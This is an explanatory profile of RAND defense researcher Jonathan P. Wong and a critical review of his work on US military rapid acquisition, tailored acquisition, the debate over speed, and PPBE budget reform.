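# Jonathan P. Wong: career and defense research at RAND

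## Marine Corps service, education and posts at RAND

Jonathan P. Wong is a defense researcher who served in the US Marine Corps from 2001 to 2011. His work at RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, covers how the US military develops, buys and adopts new technology. He had finished a doctorate at RAND's graduate school by June 2016, and in 2023 he was associate director of one of RAND's research programs for the US Army. His publications include articles on the shortened procedures that got equipment to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, a 2022 review of three decades of RAND research on defense purchasing, and a 2025 report on combining soldiers with robots and AI software.

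Most of this writing concerns defense acquisition, the process by which the US Department of Defense develops, buys and sustains weapons, information systems and services. Acquisition includes the engineering and testing before a purchase and the upkeep of equipment for as long as the forces use it.

The money for all this comes through a separate system called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution, or PPBE. Officials set priorities (planning), then match them to programs and costs over several years (programming). They turn the first part of that plan into a request to Congress (budgeting), then spend the money and check what it bought (execution). A well-run acquisition program can still stall because officials committed the funds to something else a year or two earlier, so people who want the Pentagon to buy more commercial technology often want to change PPBE. In a February 2023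 article, Wong urged them to manage their expectations of such a reform, according to his author page at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### RAND and its Army center

RAND does much of its defense work through federally funded research and development centers, which outside organizations run to give government agencies long-term research support. RAND operates four. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors one, and the Department of Defense (which RAND now also calls the Department of War) sponsors the other three. Of those three, one serves the Army, one serves the Air Force, and one serves the defense secretary's office, the Joint Staff, the Navy and the Marine Corps. All four centers produce only studies and analysis.

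The RAND Arroyo Center dates from 1982 and is the Army's only center of its kind for studies and analysis, according to RAND's *About Arroyo*. It is housed in RAND's Army Research Division, so biographies that place Wong in the "Arroyo Center" and those that place him in the "Army Research Division" refer to the same part of the organization.

The U.S. Army (2014) said in a public statement that a line in its budget covers the RAND Arroyo Center's core program, and that Army commands pay for any additional studies they want. The Army requested $38.1 million on that line for fiscal 2025, according to HigherGov's *Rand Arroyo Center*, a copy of the budget entry. If the 2014 arrangement still held, that figure excludes whatever individual commands spent on additional studies.

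The Army is closely involved in the research it pays for. A committee of senior Army leaders, chaired by the under secretary and the vice chief of staff, reviews the yearly research plan and approves individual projects. According to the center's 2021 annual report, each project also has at least one sponsor, either a general or a senior civilian official, who helps frame the question, provides access to data, follows the work and reviews the publication for accuracy. This gives Arroyo's researchers information that outsiders rarely get. It also means that the Army has a say in which questions they ask, although RAND states in its reports that they do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors.

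### Marine Corps service and education

In *Don't Learn the Wrong Lessons from Rapid Acquisition* (2016), Wong recalled that whenever the Marine Corps sent him back to Iraq, he found better equipment waiting: radios, armored vehicles, and electronic jammers against roadside bombs. He credited the wartime purchasing rules with getting it there. Those rules, which he first encountered as a user of the equipment, later became the subject of his dissertation.

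RAND's biographical note under that article calls him an infantryman. The fullest list of his military roles is in *Jonathan Puiyun Wong*, a member profile from the Pacific Council, a foreign-affairs organization in California. He was an enlisted infantryman, then an infantry officer, and also a manpower planner, which involves working out how many people a service needs and in which roles. The profile lists operational experience in Iraq and across the Western Pacific but does not mention Afghanistan, though he has written about equipping troops in both wars. Neither biography includes his rank, units or deployment dates.

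He holds a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of California San Diego and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University. The Pacific Council lists both degrees without years, so he may have earned them before, during or after his Marine Corps service. His MPhil and PhD are from the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which RAND now calls the RAND School of Public Policy. The school trains doctoral students in policy analysis inside RAND, and a faculty committee supervises and approves each dissertation.

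Wong's doctorate is the only one of his degrees that can be dated from the evidence, to between September 2015 and late June 2016. He was a doctoral candidate and an assistant policy analyst at RAND in September 2015, when he published *Patching the Pentagon's Procurement Problem* in the online magazine War on the Rocks. By late June 2016, RAND was describing him as a recent graduate.

Wong also worked as a consultant at Boston Consulting Group, where he advised clients in industrial goods and the public sector on strategic decisions. The Pacific Council says he held this job before he became an associate director at RAND but gives no years, so it could have come before or after his doctorate.

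### Posts at RAND

The September 2015 article is also the earliest dated record of Wong at RAND. He was already a doctoral candidate there, so he may well have arrived earlier, but no dated record shows the year. He was still an assistant policy analyst in June 2016, after graduating.

By the fall of 2017, Wong had become an adjunct political scientist at RAND, and he published an article on the Pentagon's enthusiasm for Silicon Valley-style innovation. He described his research focus as "the intersection of new technology and defense acquisition," which fits nearly everything he had published under his own name up to then.

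In September 2019, Wong served with William Shelton, who chaired, and Bonnie Triezenberg on the faculty committee for the dissertation *A Need for Speed?* Defense leaders had asserted that the United States could lose its superiority in space by buying satellites and other space systems too slowly. The dissertation tested that assertion with case studies and game-theoretic models (mathematical models of how rivals respond to each other's choices). Its main finding was that purchasing timelines shape the strategies that rivals adopt in space but do not necessarily decide who comes out ahead. A country at a disadvantage could make up for it with fairly simple backup systems. These conclusions are the doctoral student's and not necessarily Wong's, but in December 2020 he published an article on the trouble that a fixation on speed can cause in weapons programs.

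The most recent dated note on Wong's posts is from May 2023, when he presented *Improving Defense Acquisition*, his review of RAND's acquisition research, at a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. He was then associate director of the Arroyo Center's Strategy, Doctrine, and Resources Program, a policy researcher at RAND and a professor at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. The program is one of three at Arroyo. In its 2021 report, RAND listed seven subjects for the program, including competition with major rivals, operational concepts (ideas about how forces should fight), the stationing of troops, alliances and the use of resources.

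Army acquisition was not on that list, and RAND assigned it to a different program, Forces and Logistics. Wong's research on purchasing therefore did not come from his management post. His 2022 review, *Improving defense acquisition*, came from another RAND center. Its catalog entry lists the Department of the Air Force and a program of Project AIR FORCE, RAND's center for that service, as contributors. By 2023 he described his focus more broadly, as how new technologies, operational concepts and processes shape the way militaries fight. He also listed work on logistics, manpower, intelligence policy and strategy.

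His undated CSIS author page gives the same associate director's title. A 2025 RAND report lists him as first author, so he was still publishing with RAND two years after the symposium, but the author list does not show which post he held by then.

### Coauthors and other reports

Teams write RAND's longer reports, and Wong's co-authors have changed with the subject. *Improving Defense Acquisition*, the 2022 acquisition review, has seven authors, with Wong listed first and Obaid Younossi second. Wong and Younossi are also named on the slides for the 2023 symposium. *One Team, One Fight*, the 2025 Army report by Wong, Hou and colleagues, also has seven authors, but only Wong had worked on the review. RAND lists him twelfth of thirteen authors, with Yool Kim first, on a study of how the military could use commercial space services. The bookseller ThriftBooks, in *Most Popular Books*, lists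 two more titles under his name, one on getting the Army's 82nd Airborne Division into distant theaters and one on a capability framework for "Home Affairs."

Joslyn Fleming is the only person who worked with Wong on two separate projects in these studies, though two shared reports are too few to call her a frequent coauthor. Younossi is also listed with him twice, but both times for the acquisition review.

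In the first of the two reports, *Equipping the 21st Century Marine Corps* (2021), Fleming, Wong and Lewis studied Wong's old service. They examined provisional units, which the Marine Corps assembles for a particular mission and later dissolves. Regional commanders were asking for more forces, and the Marine Corps met the demand partly with these units. But its normal way of deploying units did not suit temporary ones, and it had no specific policy for checking what they needed or managing what they received. The report recommended combining several measures rather than relying on a single fix. Fleming and Wong later discussed the work with Frerichs, a host of the naval affairs podcast Sea Control.

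The second is much larger. In *New Directions for Projecting Land Power in the Indo-Pacific*, Wong, Mazarr and colleagues (2022) asked what the US Army could usefully do against China in a region of long sea distances. Wong is listed first of 22 authors, which is the only indication of his role because the front matter names no project leader. U.S. Army Pacific, the headquarters for Army forces in the region, sponsored the research, and Wong's program at Arroyo carried it out.

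The team began with China's strategy and the problems it would create for American forces. They then worked through the constraints on any land force there: whether host countries would grant access, whether enough ships and aircraft existed to move the troops, how exposed the bases would be, and how to keep everyone supplied. From past Army doctrine, current proposals and the opinions of RAND specialists they drew up three roles for the Army:

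- a "visible commitment force" that shows day to day that the United States is committed, and can send small, specially designed units in a crisis;
- a "battlefield enabler" that provides services the other branches depend on;
- an "information multiplier" that runs sensors and communications across the region.

The team tested these roles in three invented scenarios: Chinese coercion of the Philippines, an invasion of Taiwan, and a Chinese land intervention against India with modest American support for India. It held a four-hour roundtable on each. More than 30 RAND specialists took part, many in two or three sessions. The people who had developed a concept pitched it, the group played out the scenario, and participants then rated which Army missions and capabilities mattered most.

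Wong and colleagues concluded that many parts of the region lacked the supply, surveillance and communications networks for a large operation, and that extra combat units would be largely irrelevant until those networks existed. They advised the Army to plan around functions it could combine as needed, instead of around standard units as it usually did. They found few promising options for striking China outside the main area of fighting, and considered those few dangerous.

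All of this rests on structured expert judgment. The specialists came from a single institution, and some assessed ideas their own colleagues had just presented, so the exercise is better at exposing unworkable ideas than at predicting how a war would go. The team acknowledged that the basic ideas were familiar and that most of the findings were already part of the thinking at U.S. Army Pacific.

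In a preliminary analysis, the team found that the Army's long-range missiles and artillery faced too many constraints to have a decisive effect in most of the scenarios. The team also doubted that the Army could make a lasting case, on cost and feasibility, for these weapons over what the other services could offer. RAND published that judgment in the summary of the report, which the Army had commissioned and had the right to review for accuracy.

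## Wartime rapid acquisition and its lessons for peacetime

Rapid acquisition gets urgently needed equipment to deployed troops through shortened procedures instead of the full acquisition process. In articles from 2015, 2016 and 2017, Wong examined how the Pentagon used it in Iraq and Afghanistan. Each article credited it with successes, but his advice on how to fund and organize it changed.

### From request to equipment

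The ordinary acquisition process is slow at every stage. *Warfighter Support* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that confirming a military need could take up to ten months on average. Developing and buying the equipment generally took two years or longer, and the budget cycle ran nearly two years before any spending began.

The Army, the Marine Corps and the Joint Staff each ran a faster route for urgent wartime needs. The auditors traced the same seven steps through all three:

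1. Someone in the war zone identified a need, and an officer of at least colonel's rank submitted a request. It could name a product or just describe the problem.
2. Commanders in Iraq or Afghanistan endorsed it.
3. The regional headquarters, U.S. Central Command or its Army or Marine component, confirmed or rejected it.
4. A headquarters in the United States approved it. If the need affected several services, a small Pentagon office called the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell then chose a service or agency to meet it.
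5. That sponsor found the money in its own budget, in another program's budget or in a wartime supplemental appropriation.
6. A program office signed a contract.
7. The program office oversaw production and delivered the first equipment to the war zone.

Officials saved time by leaving out work that ordinary programs require. In *Applying Rapid Acquisition Policy Lessons for Defense Innovation*, Wong (2017) compared the result to a shortcut across the bends of a hiking trail, which is quicker but unsuitable for regular use. Nobody planned for maintenance, and the equipment often did not suit every environment. Officials also had more freedom to move money. An ordinary program must notify Congress when it uses funds for a new purpose, but Wong wrote in 2016 that rapid programs were largely exempt. However, GAO described dollar ceilings on such transfers, and the Pentagon obtained congressional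 approval to move $624 million in 2009.

GAO's *Urgent Warfighter Needs* (2012) also linked shorter waits to contracts that officials awarded without competing bids or before agreeing on a price, practices that could affect what the government paid. Congress had gone further in 2004, allowing the defense secretary to waive contracting laws and draw on any available defense funds, up to $100 million a year, when an equipment gap had already led to combat deaths. The Pentagon used this power only four times through 2009, for $170 million in total, so it explains little of the overall speed.

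In 2004 the deputy defense secretary set a standard of 120 days for the most pressing needs. Staff found it so hard to meet that they informally stretched it to as much as two years. GAO found that 26 of the 30 joint-route projects with usable dates had met the looser standard or expected to. The 21 projects that had delivered took a median of 13 months, but that count starts only at step four. In the 13 cases where the earlier audit could document it, getting from a drafted request to a commander's endorsement took from 6 to 446 days.

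### How the rules changed

For his 2017 article, Wong gathered 27 documents covering all seven of the Pentagon's rapid acquisition policies between 2002 and 2012. He compared successive versions, reasoning that officials' decisions to add, keep or drop provisions would show which ones worked. He also interviewed staff who ran the policies and four former leaders, including a defense secretary and a chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He found three trends.

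In 2002 only the Army, Navy and Air Force had rapid acquisition policies, and the Army's was three paragraphs long. All three were generally designed to get existing products to troops within a fixed time, from 120 days in the Army to 270 in the Navy. No commercial product could stop the increasingly lethal roadside bombs in Iraq, so officials rewrote the rules to allow new technology. This slowed some projects. According to GAO, commanders twice requested an experimental weapon that disperses crowds by causing a burning sensation on the skin, but withdrew both requests in 2008 without receiving it.

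Most services required a three-star general or admiral to approve a rapid program, in effect replacing a series of bureaucratic checks with the judgment of leaders who cared about immediate usefulness. The former defense secretary and the former chairman both told Wong that championing these programs had been a priority for them. But the auditors found that the defense secretary's office waited for the services to request its emergency powers, and that one order of communications equipment was delayed for 131 days while officials settled which service would pay. Senior leaders seem to have given consistent attention only to the best-known programs.

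**Informal checks on waste.** Most of the rapid acquisition routes had no money of their own, so program officers had to persuade other people to give up theirs. Wong argued that wasteful proposals failed at this step. He considered this unplanned check and the other informal controls "remarkably effective." His evidence is a short list of products that succeeded, and he names no bad program that failed to get funding.

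The largest purchases also did not go through that search. Wong estimated spending on rapid acquisition at up to $103 billion for fiscal years 2002 to 2012. Of that, $72.7 billion went to the heavily armored vehicles known as MRAPs (for "mine-resistant, ambush-protected") and to the Joint Improvised Explosive Device Defeat Organization (JIEDDO). Congress provided emergency money for the MRAPs, and JIEDDO had a regular budget, so by Wong's figures at least 70 percent of the spending was not subject to the check he describes.

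### The jammers and combat feedback

The Pentagon set up JIEDDO to counter roadside bombs. Insurgents in Iraq detonated the most sophisticated ones with cell phones and long-range cordless phones, and the American jammers that could block those signals were bulky devices made for aircraft. A Navy jammer called Acorn, developed in the 1980s to protect docked ships, looked more promising. In 2003 Army scientists rewired it to block one type of bomb. Insurgents could get around it just by changing frequencies, and it also jammed American radios.

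According to Wong, more than 15 types of jammer followed over about five years. Troops received each one quickly, and their experience shaped the next design. Sometimes they used different types together so that engineers could compare them. By 2009 insurgents were abandoning remote detonation and going back to setting off bombs by wire.

Wong wrote that JIEDDO spent almost $17 billion on jammers, but he probably attributed the spending to the wrong organization. According to GAO, Congress had given JIEDDO nearly $16 billion for all of its work through fiscal 2009, so JIEDDO cannot have paid the full amount by then. The sum itself is plausible, since Shachtman (2011), in *The Secret History of Iraq's Invisible War*, reports that the Pentagon spent over $17 billion in total on more than 50,000 jammers.

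Wong argued that quick feedback from combat mattered as much as the purchasing rules in developing the jammers. The sequence of events fits his argument, because the enemy kept adapting and exposing the weaknesses of each design. But the jammers also had a huge budget and the attention of senior leaders, and he has no comparison case with the money but not the feedback.

Combat use did not guarantee feedback, either, because somebody had to be responsible for collecting information on how equipment performed. Troops in Iraq asked for round-the-clock aerial surveillance and got Angel Fire, which worked only in daylight. It stayed in use for more than 18 months without meeting their need, and joint officials told GAO that the responsible service had not tracked how well it worked. In 2007, the Joint Staff had tried to require reports on whether equipment from the joint route was working, but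 the effort collapsed when the regional commands and the services each said the other was responsible.

The jammers could also only block detonation signals. Even the most sophisticated ones, the Army's Duke series, could not locate or deceive the sender, so the Army had to pay for other electronic warfare systems as well. In Afghanistan, Army forces identified buried bombs with pressure plates as the emerging threat, and those have no radio signal to jam. Bombs injured 378 American troops there in July 2010, about 15 times the figure from two years before, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Calming the IED Storm*. These figures are not adjusted for the number of troops deployed, but they show that countering one kind of trigger in Iraq had not ended the threat from roadside bombs.

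### The radio and requests from troops

Wong expected this narrowness from a system that starts with requests from the field. Troops want their immediate problem solved, so they tend to ask for improvements to what they have. He offered the AN/PRC-117G radio as an exception.

The Pentagon had been working since 1997 on the Joint Tactical Radio System (JTRS), a single family of radios meant to replace many separate models. Software uploads would let the radios take on new frequencies and functions. In 2002 the Pentagon planned to invest close to $3 billion in JTRS over five years, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008). By 2009 the system still had many development problems.

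Harris, a private company, had anticipated this. It spent $200 million of its own money on a less ambitious radio and had it ready in 2008, according to Keller, the chief editor of a military technology magazine. The radio could not connect as many users as JTRS promised, but it could carry data. Marines at checkpoints in Afghanistan were scanning people's biometric details but could not check them against a database on the spot. Harris made sure they knew about the radio, and they requested it through rapid acquisition.

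Defense Industry Daily's *Soldier Battle JTRS* reports that JTRS ran over budget and that some parts were canceled, but the radios for individual soldiers survived. Keller's further claim that the Pentagon canceled JTRS before it produced a single radio therefore goes too far.

The radio does not support Wong's point about combat feedback, since Harris took on its development before the Marines asked for anything. It is also a weak example of innovation from below, because the idea came from a company betting that a Pentagon program would run late. The rapid route added a quick way to buy the result. Other requests also began with the supplier. Army officials told GAO that troops often based their requests on products proposed by the Rapid Equipping Force, an Army office that supplied commanders with off-the-shelf technology.

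In 2009, the Army was receiving about 290 requests a month. Its officials estimated that 97 percent were for equipment the Army already had, partly because it was sending units on missions they were not equipped for. This supports Wong's view that requests from troops rarely lead to anything revolutionary.

### Who should pay

In his 2015 article, Wong argued that the United States should expect more surprises like the roadside bomb and should prepare by making rapid acquisition permanent. The Pentagon's budgeting system dates from 1962 and favors long-term investments, so he wanted rapid programs to have their own lines in the regular procurement budget. Otherwise, he warned, officers would keep "robbing one program to pay for another." He also wanted clearer rules and better guidance for the troops making requests. He proposed consolidating some of the Pentagon's more than 30 rapid acquisition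 organizations, with one joint office and a smaller one for each service.

By 2017 he was describing the same scramble for money as a useful filter. He now attributed the accusations of waste against JIEDDO to its ready funding.

The evidence on speed supports his earlier position. Trouble getting funds was the main cause of delay in 11 of the 23 cases GAO studied. Commanders in Iraq wanted vans with X-ray equipment that could find explosives or people hidden in vehicles. The vans were a commercial product and a high priority, but the Army did not fund them until the last of three installments, and those requested through the joint route took 509 days to arrive. Service officials admitted they were reluctant to spend their own money on a joint need without a promise of repayment. A good proposal could therefore stall because nobody wanted to pay for it. But the auditors mostly chose cases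 in which equipment had reached the troops, so their sample cannot show how many bad proposals failed for lack of funding.

Wong acknowledged in 2017 that wartime supplemental funds had "almost certainly" made money easier to find. Without those funds, worthwhile projects would fail along with wasteful ones.

His two positions can be reconciled only in part. A small permanent fund could pay for trials, while anything larger would still have to compete for money. A trailer-mounted flamethrower for clearing vegetation where insurgents hid bombs was funded in a similar way. The Rapid Equipping Force paid $68,500 for a prototype, and larger sums followed until there was enough for ten, but officials spent almost a year arranging the money. Wong did not propose this split in either article. The dedicated budget lines he wanted in 2015 would have removed the filter he praised in 2017, and in 2017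 he did not mention the earlier proposal.

### Carrying wartime practice into peacetime

Wong warned about rapid acquisition in June 2016, between those two articles. The Pentagon had just written it into its main purchasing regulations, and the Air Force was buying its new B-21 bomber through a rapid capabilities office. Wong objected that the wartime system had worked under special conditions. The military had a clear problem to solve and could test equipment in combat immediately, and Congress accepted weaker oversight because troops were dying. Even so, some programs were wasteful, and questions remained about how JIEDDO had spent its budget.

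He advised the Pentagon to reserve its rapid procedures for wartime and not to force a program as large as the B-21 through them. For ordinary programs, he wanted troops involved in testing earlier, and no penalty for the contractor or the military when a failed design had to be redone. This advice is compatible with his 2015 call for a permanent system if that system stays small and mostly idle between wars.

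The MRAP shows why he worried. Marines in Iraq asked for the vehicles in 2005, but the Marine Corps at first refused because they were expensive and did not fit its plans. The defense secretary intervened to overrule it, and Congress provided $50.7 billion. (Wong's 2015 article put the cost at $8 billion, which is far too low; GAO's *Warfighter Support* (2011) counted over $44 billion worth of MRAPs.) More than 23,000 reached the troops, and Wong cites an estimate that they cut potential casualties by half. But the vehicles built for Iraq proved unusable in Afghanistan, so the military had to develop another version. Frank Kendall, a senior Pentagon acquisition official, later said the military was abandoning both versions because they did not meet long-term needs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Acquisitions Requires Deliberation*. Spending this much on vehicles that were later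 abandoned may have been acceptable in an emergency, when they saved lives, but it would be hard to justify in peacetime.

In 2017 Wong applied these lessons to the offices the Pentagon was creating to bring in ideas from Silicon Valley. He recommended keeping them small and spreading them across the department so they would not compete with conventional programs for money. He also wanted leaders to be ready to reorganize them as technology changed. One of the offices, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, had recently been overhauled, which he cited as a promising sign.

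The case for dispersal is open to question because it is based on the same scattered network that Wong had wanted to consolidate two years earlier. In 2011, GAO told Congress that the organizations handling urgent needs overlapped and might be duplicating work. Wong also conceded that the new offices were probably too ambitious to avoid a fight over resources.

Wong considered support from senior leaders the most important lesson of wartime rapid acquisition. Even during the wars, the Army had resisted buying Palantir's intelligence software, which its own analysts preferred, because the service was developing its own system. Wong expected such resistance to grow in peacetime, when leaders have less reason to step in. As defense secretary, Ashton Carter had championed the department's innovation offices. Wong wrote that Carter's successor, James Mattis, appeared to support them, but with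 less energy.

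## Matching the acquisition process to the weapon program

In 2016, Wong objected to buying the B-21 bomber through rapid procedures, partly because he thought they didn't suit the program. His later work turned this concern into a general recommendation. The first recommendation in *Improving Defense Acquisition*, the 2022 RAND review he led, is tailored acquisition, which means choosing a program's oversight, contracts, schedule and tolerance of risk to suit what the military is buying.

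### What the review covered

In 1986, three RAND researchers summarized what RAND had learned about buying weapons. Wong and six co-authors set out to update that summary. They gathered 89 public RAND reports on acquisition published since then, which totaled more than 20,000 pages according to Wong's 2023 slides. They left out studies that later ones had replaced, and when several reports gave the same advice, they kept the clearest. They assessed the remaining 44 in a spreadsheet under 13 topics, including cost, schedule, the workforce and joint programs. They did no new primary research.

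The team identified eight challenges. Missions keep changing, and so do the companies that supply the military. Equipment has to work with the equipment of other services and allies, withstand cyberattacks and be upgradable over a long life. The Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce by about half in the 1990s and later had to rebuild it. Costs keep rising, and the incentives of the people who run programs often conflict with the results the Pentagon wants.

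RAND found that development in 46 programs from the 1970s to the 1990s cost almost 60 percent more on average than officials had estimated when it formally began. A separate RAND study of 35 programs put average total cost growth at about 60 percent. Government decisions to change requirements, schedules or quantities accounted for roughly 42 of those 60 percentage points, and poor cost estimates for about 10. Some of the 42 points may reflect larger orders, but better forecasting alone would probably not reduce cost growth much.

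Tailoring is one of four themes in the review's recommendations. The team also wanted the Pentagon to attract companies that do not usually sell to the military, while planning far enough ahead to keep its traditional suppliers in business. One tool is the "other transaction" agreement, a contract outside the standard federal purchasing rules. Another is venture capital. An Army fund backed a battery-management company whose product would save the service an estimated $375 million over five years.

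The workforce theme concerns training and incentives. Managers who find savings may lose that money from their program's budget, and those who spend slowly risk a cut, so managers have reason to sign contracts too early. The fourth theme is better data on whether reforms work. This was an additional point in the 2022 report, and Wong and Younossi made it a full theme in the 2023 symposium version.

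### Four kinds of program

To show how tailoring might work, the team sorted programs by how soon the military needs the equipment and how large a technical advance it requires. They adapted the scheme from a RAND report from 2000 by Birkler and colleagues on novel weapon systems.

| | Evolutionary technology (gradual improvement) | Revolutionary technology (a major advance) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | Streamlined oversight; more prototypes; few changes to requirements | Streamlined oversight; more prototypes; greater tolerance of risk; flexible contracts; looser government claims on intellectual property |
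| **Long timeline** | Few changes to requirements; longer contracts; more planning for upkeep, upgrades and compatibility with other systems | More prototypes; greater tolerance of risk; longer contracts; more planning for upkeep, upgrades and compatibility with other systems |

U.S. Special Operations Command, which has its own purchasing system with limited oversight, is the model for short timelines. Its rapid programs are fairly small, and it tests prototypes early to find problems before troops depend on the equipment. Ships and aircraft take much longer to design and build. Long contracts give their suppliers a reason to invest in factories and training, and can protect both sides from swings in the price of materials such as titanium.

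The technology column determines how much a program should change during development. If the advance is modest, managers can keep the requirements steady and avoid the overruns that come from adding features. If it is large, nobody can define the final product at the start, so managers need to be able to revise the design between rounds of testing without fearing cancellation.

The MRAP armored vehicle could serve as an example of a short timeline combined with evolutionary technology, although this placement does not come from the review. Troops needed protection urgently, and a heavily armored truck did not require a scientific breakthrough. The table lists extra planning for upkeep only under long timelines, but upkeep was one of the MRAP's problems. In a December 2020 essay on speed for CSIS's *Bad Idea* series, Wong wrote that leaders had deliberately neglected upkeep to deliver the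 vehicles sooner, and that maintaining them sometimes took "Herculean" efforts. The review says every program must consider cybersecurity, obsolescence and compatibility with other systems, but it gives no rule for how much of this a rushed program can skip.

The advice for long programs with revolutionary technology is the hardest to follow because it combines longer contracts with more technical risk. To qualify for a multiyear contract, a program must show that its design, technical risk and order quantity will be stable. Elsewhere the review advises expensive programs to stick to evolutionary technology, citing the Army's Future Combat Systems, which attempted a major technological leap with heavy early investment. That program failed and damaged Army acquisition for years.

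### Evidence for tailoring

Wong and his co-authors acknowledged that the Pentagon had not used tailoring enough for anyone to show that it improves results. The department had adopted the Adaptive Acquisition Framework in January 2020, 15 months before the team finished its draft. The framework gives programs separate pathways for urgent needs, software, rapid prototyping and major weapons, among others. Wong and Younossi acknowledged the lack of evidence again in 2023.

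The evidence for tailoring the process to the program is indirect. The review summarizes RAND's work on eight programs whose cost overruns were large enough to trigger the Nunn-McCurdy law, which requires the Pentagon to notify Congress. Immature technology or unexpected complexity contributed to the overruns in five of them. This supports the view that officials should manage a program differently depending on its technical risk. But RAND studied these programs because they had gone wrong, so the findings cannot show how often programs with immature technology succeed, or whether a tailored process would have prevented these overruns.

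RAND's earlier case studies also found that tailoring is difficult inside the Pentagon. Senior leaders change jobs often, and their successors may not support an unusual arrangement. Staff have little incentive to depart from standard procedure, and few understand the whole acquisition process well enough to know which parts they can safely change. RAND researchers ran a policy game in which participants acted out decisions under the new framework. It suggested that acquisition staff did not properly understand the risks of moving a program between pathways, for example from rapid prototyping to the process for major weapons.

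The review proposes addressing these obstacles through a better understanding of which methods suit which programs. It cites a 2020 RAND study of 62 ways to make acquisition more responsive, which identified 49 program features that could affect how well they work. The study is useful, but it also shows that the four-way table leaves out most of what a manager needs to choose a method, because the table covers only timeline and technical risk.

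Relying on one institution's reports creates other problems. Many of the studies were commissioned by the organizations whose purchasing they examined, and the Air Force funded the review itself. The 89 reports include Wong's dissertation and several studies that Younossi and another co-author, Philip Anton, helped write. Agreement among colleagues who share methods and clients is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers. The team also found no recent RAND publication that addressed how the Pentagon sets requirements or allocates money, although the team considered both topics critical. The review does summarize all 89 reports in an appendix, so readers can check what the team left out.

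In 2023 Wong and Younossi asked why the Pentagon still struggled with acquisition when RAND's advice had barely changed since 1986. They conceded that the advice might be ineffective or impossible to carry out, but thought it much more likely that the Pentagon's goals kept changing. The Pentagon wanted performance in the 1950s, lower costs in the 1960s and faster delivery after the attacks of September 2001. It then returned to costs, until the war in Ukraine and competition with China made speed urgent again. This history is plausible, but ruling out ineffective or impractical advice would require outcome data that Wong and Younossi say is missing.

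### The argument over speed

In his 2020 essay for CSIS, Wong had already warned about this renewed interest in speed. The Defense Innovation Unit was advertising that it signed contracts an average of 127 days after asking for proposals, and an Air Force office held events where companies could sign contracts on the spot. The services were also trying to speed up their largest programs, including a new nuclear missile. Wong agreed that slow programs often have other problems and can deliver outdated equipment, as with the F-22 fighter. But he argued that putting the schedule first almost always means spending more or accepting lower performance. If that happens repeatedly, Congress can lose confidence in a program.

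He recommended "fast iteration" instead, which meant getting a working version to troops, studying how they used it and continuing to improve it. He based this on the wartime jammers, but in the same essay he called them a possible dead end because they had little use in general electronic warfare. Iteration can evidently produce a very good solution to a narrow problem, so it does not remove the danger of short-sighted design.

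Bill Greenwalt, a former senior Pentagon official for industrial policy, and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, made the strongest case for speed in a February 2021 report. They argued that short deadlines encourage invention because engineers have to build something, test it and try again, while long planning rewards people for predicting what the military will need many years later. They found that the time from identifying a need to awarding a contract had grown from about one year in 1950 to seven, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's dated budget process too slow to beat China, new report says* (2021). Development times for new aircraft had quadrupled between 1970 and 2020.

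Greenwalt (2021), in the companion article *Competing in Time*, added that the F-35 fighter took another 21 years to enter service. He expected the existing system to deliver only marginal improvements by 2035 or 2040, by which time China could have gone through four or more rounds of innovation. In his view, a program can meet its budget and specifications and still fail because the enemy has advanced in the meantime. Wong's essay mostly weighs speed against cost and performance within a program, so it does not fully address this problem.

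The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Greenwalt and Patt cited the B-52 bomber, which went through 13 design iterations in 12 years, as an example to follow, and wanted the Pentagon to value learning as well as quick delivery. Wong recommended something similar. They differ mainly on oversight. Greenwalt blamed central planning and compliance rules, and accused officials and congressional staff of "outright sabotage" of earlier reforms. Wong and his co-authors wrote that programs need oversight to survive politically.

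Neither position has strong evidence behind it. Greenwalt and Patt's figures show that acquisition has slowed, but weapons have also become more complex, and the figures don't isolate the delay caused by oversight. Wong's 2020 essay names no program that lost congressional support because it moved too fast. The Stimson Center's *‘Goldplating’ — Not Speed — is the Real Problem in Weapons Acquisition* offers a third explanation, that designs are overambitious. If that is right, removing reviews would reduce paperwork but would not make the weapons easier to build.

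### Budget reform and commercial technology

Greenwalt and Patt also wanted to change PPBE, the Pentagon's budgeting system. They proposed testing a more flexible way to fund work on one or two urgent military problems and creating an expert commission to study wider reform. Congress created such a commission in a law signed in December 2021 (Commission on PPBE Reform, *Status Update*, 2023).

In the 2022 review, Wong and his co-authors cited Greenwalt and Patt when they wrote that slow budgeting prevents the military from adopting the latest technology. Wong was more doubtful in February 2023, when he wrote another of CSIS's *Bad Idea* essays alone. He pointed out that stealth aircraft, GPS and modern precision-guided weapons all appeared after the Pentagon adopted PPBE. Lockheed paid for its own stealth demonstrator. Commercially available parts made up 85 percent of the system cost of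 the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb. In each case the innovators worked for or with an organization that could afford to wait for a production contract.

He therefore questioned how many useful technologies depended on startups short of cash. The leading companies in commercial AI at the time included Alphabet and Microsoft, which had plenty of capital. Congress also often passes the defense budget months late, and changes inside the Pentagon cannot prevent that. Wong still considered PPBE needlessly complex, but he objected to redesigning the whole system around one kind of supplier before anyone knew how common the problem was.

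It was reasonable to ask for that number, but his three successes cannot show how many good ideas ran out of money. A rich company that can afford to wait for the Pentagon may also decide that selling to it isn't worth the trouble. The 2022 review notes that the department is a small customer in many commercial markets. Wong had given a better reason for reform in 2020, when he complained that the budget process could not quickly drop failing projects or put more money into promising ones. His proposal for fast iteration depends on fixing that problem, whether or not startups benefit.

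### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon has since made speed its official priority. On November 7, 2025, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth presented a set of memoranda that the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* describes as the next phase of acquisition. One memorandum renamed the Defense Acquisition System the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing," according to *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026) quotes the memorandum's central statement: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle."

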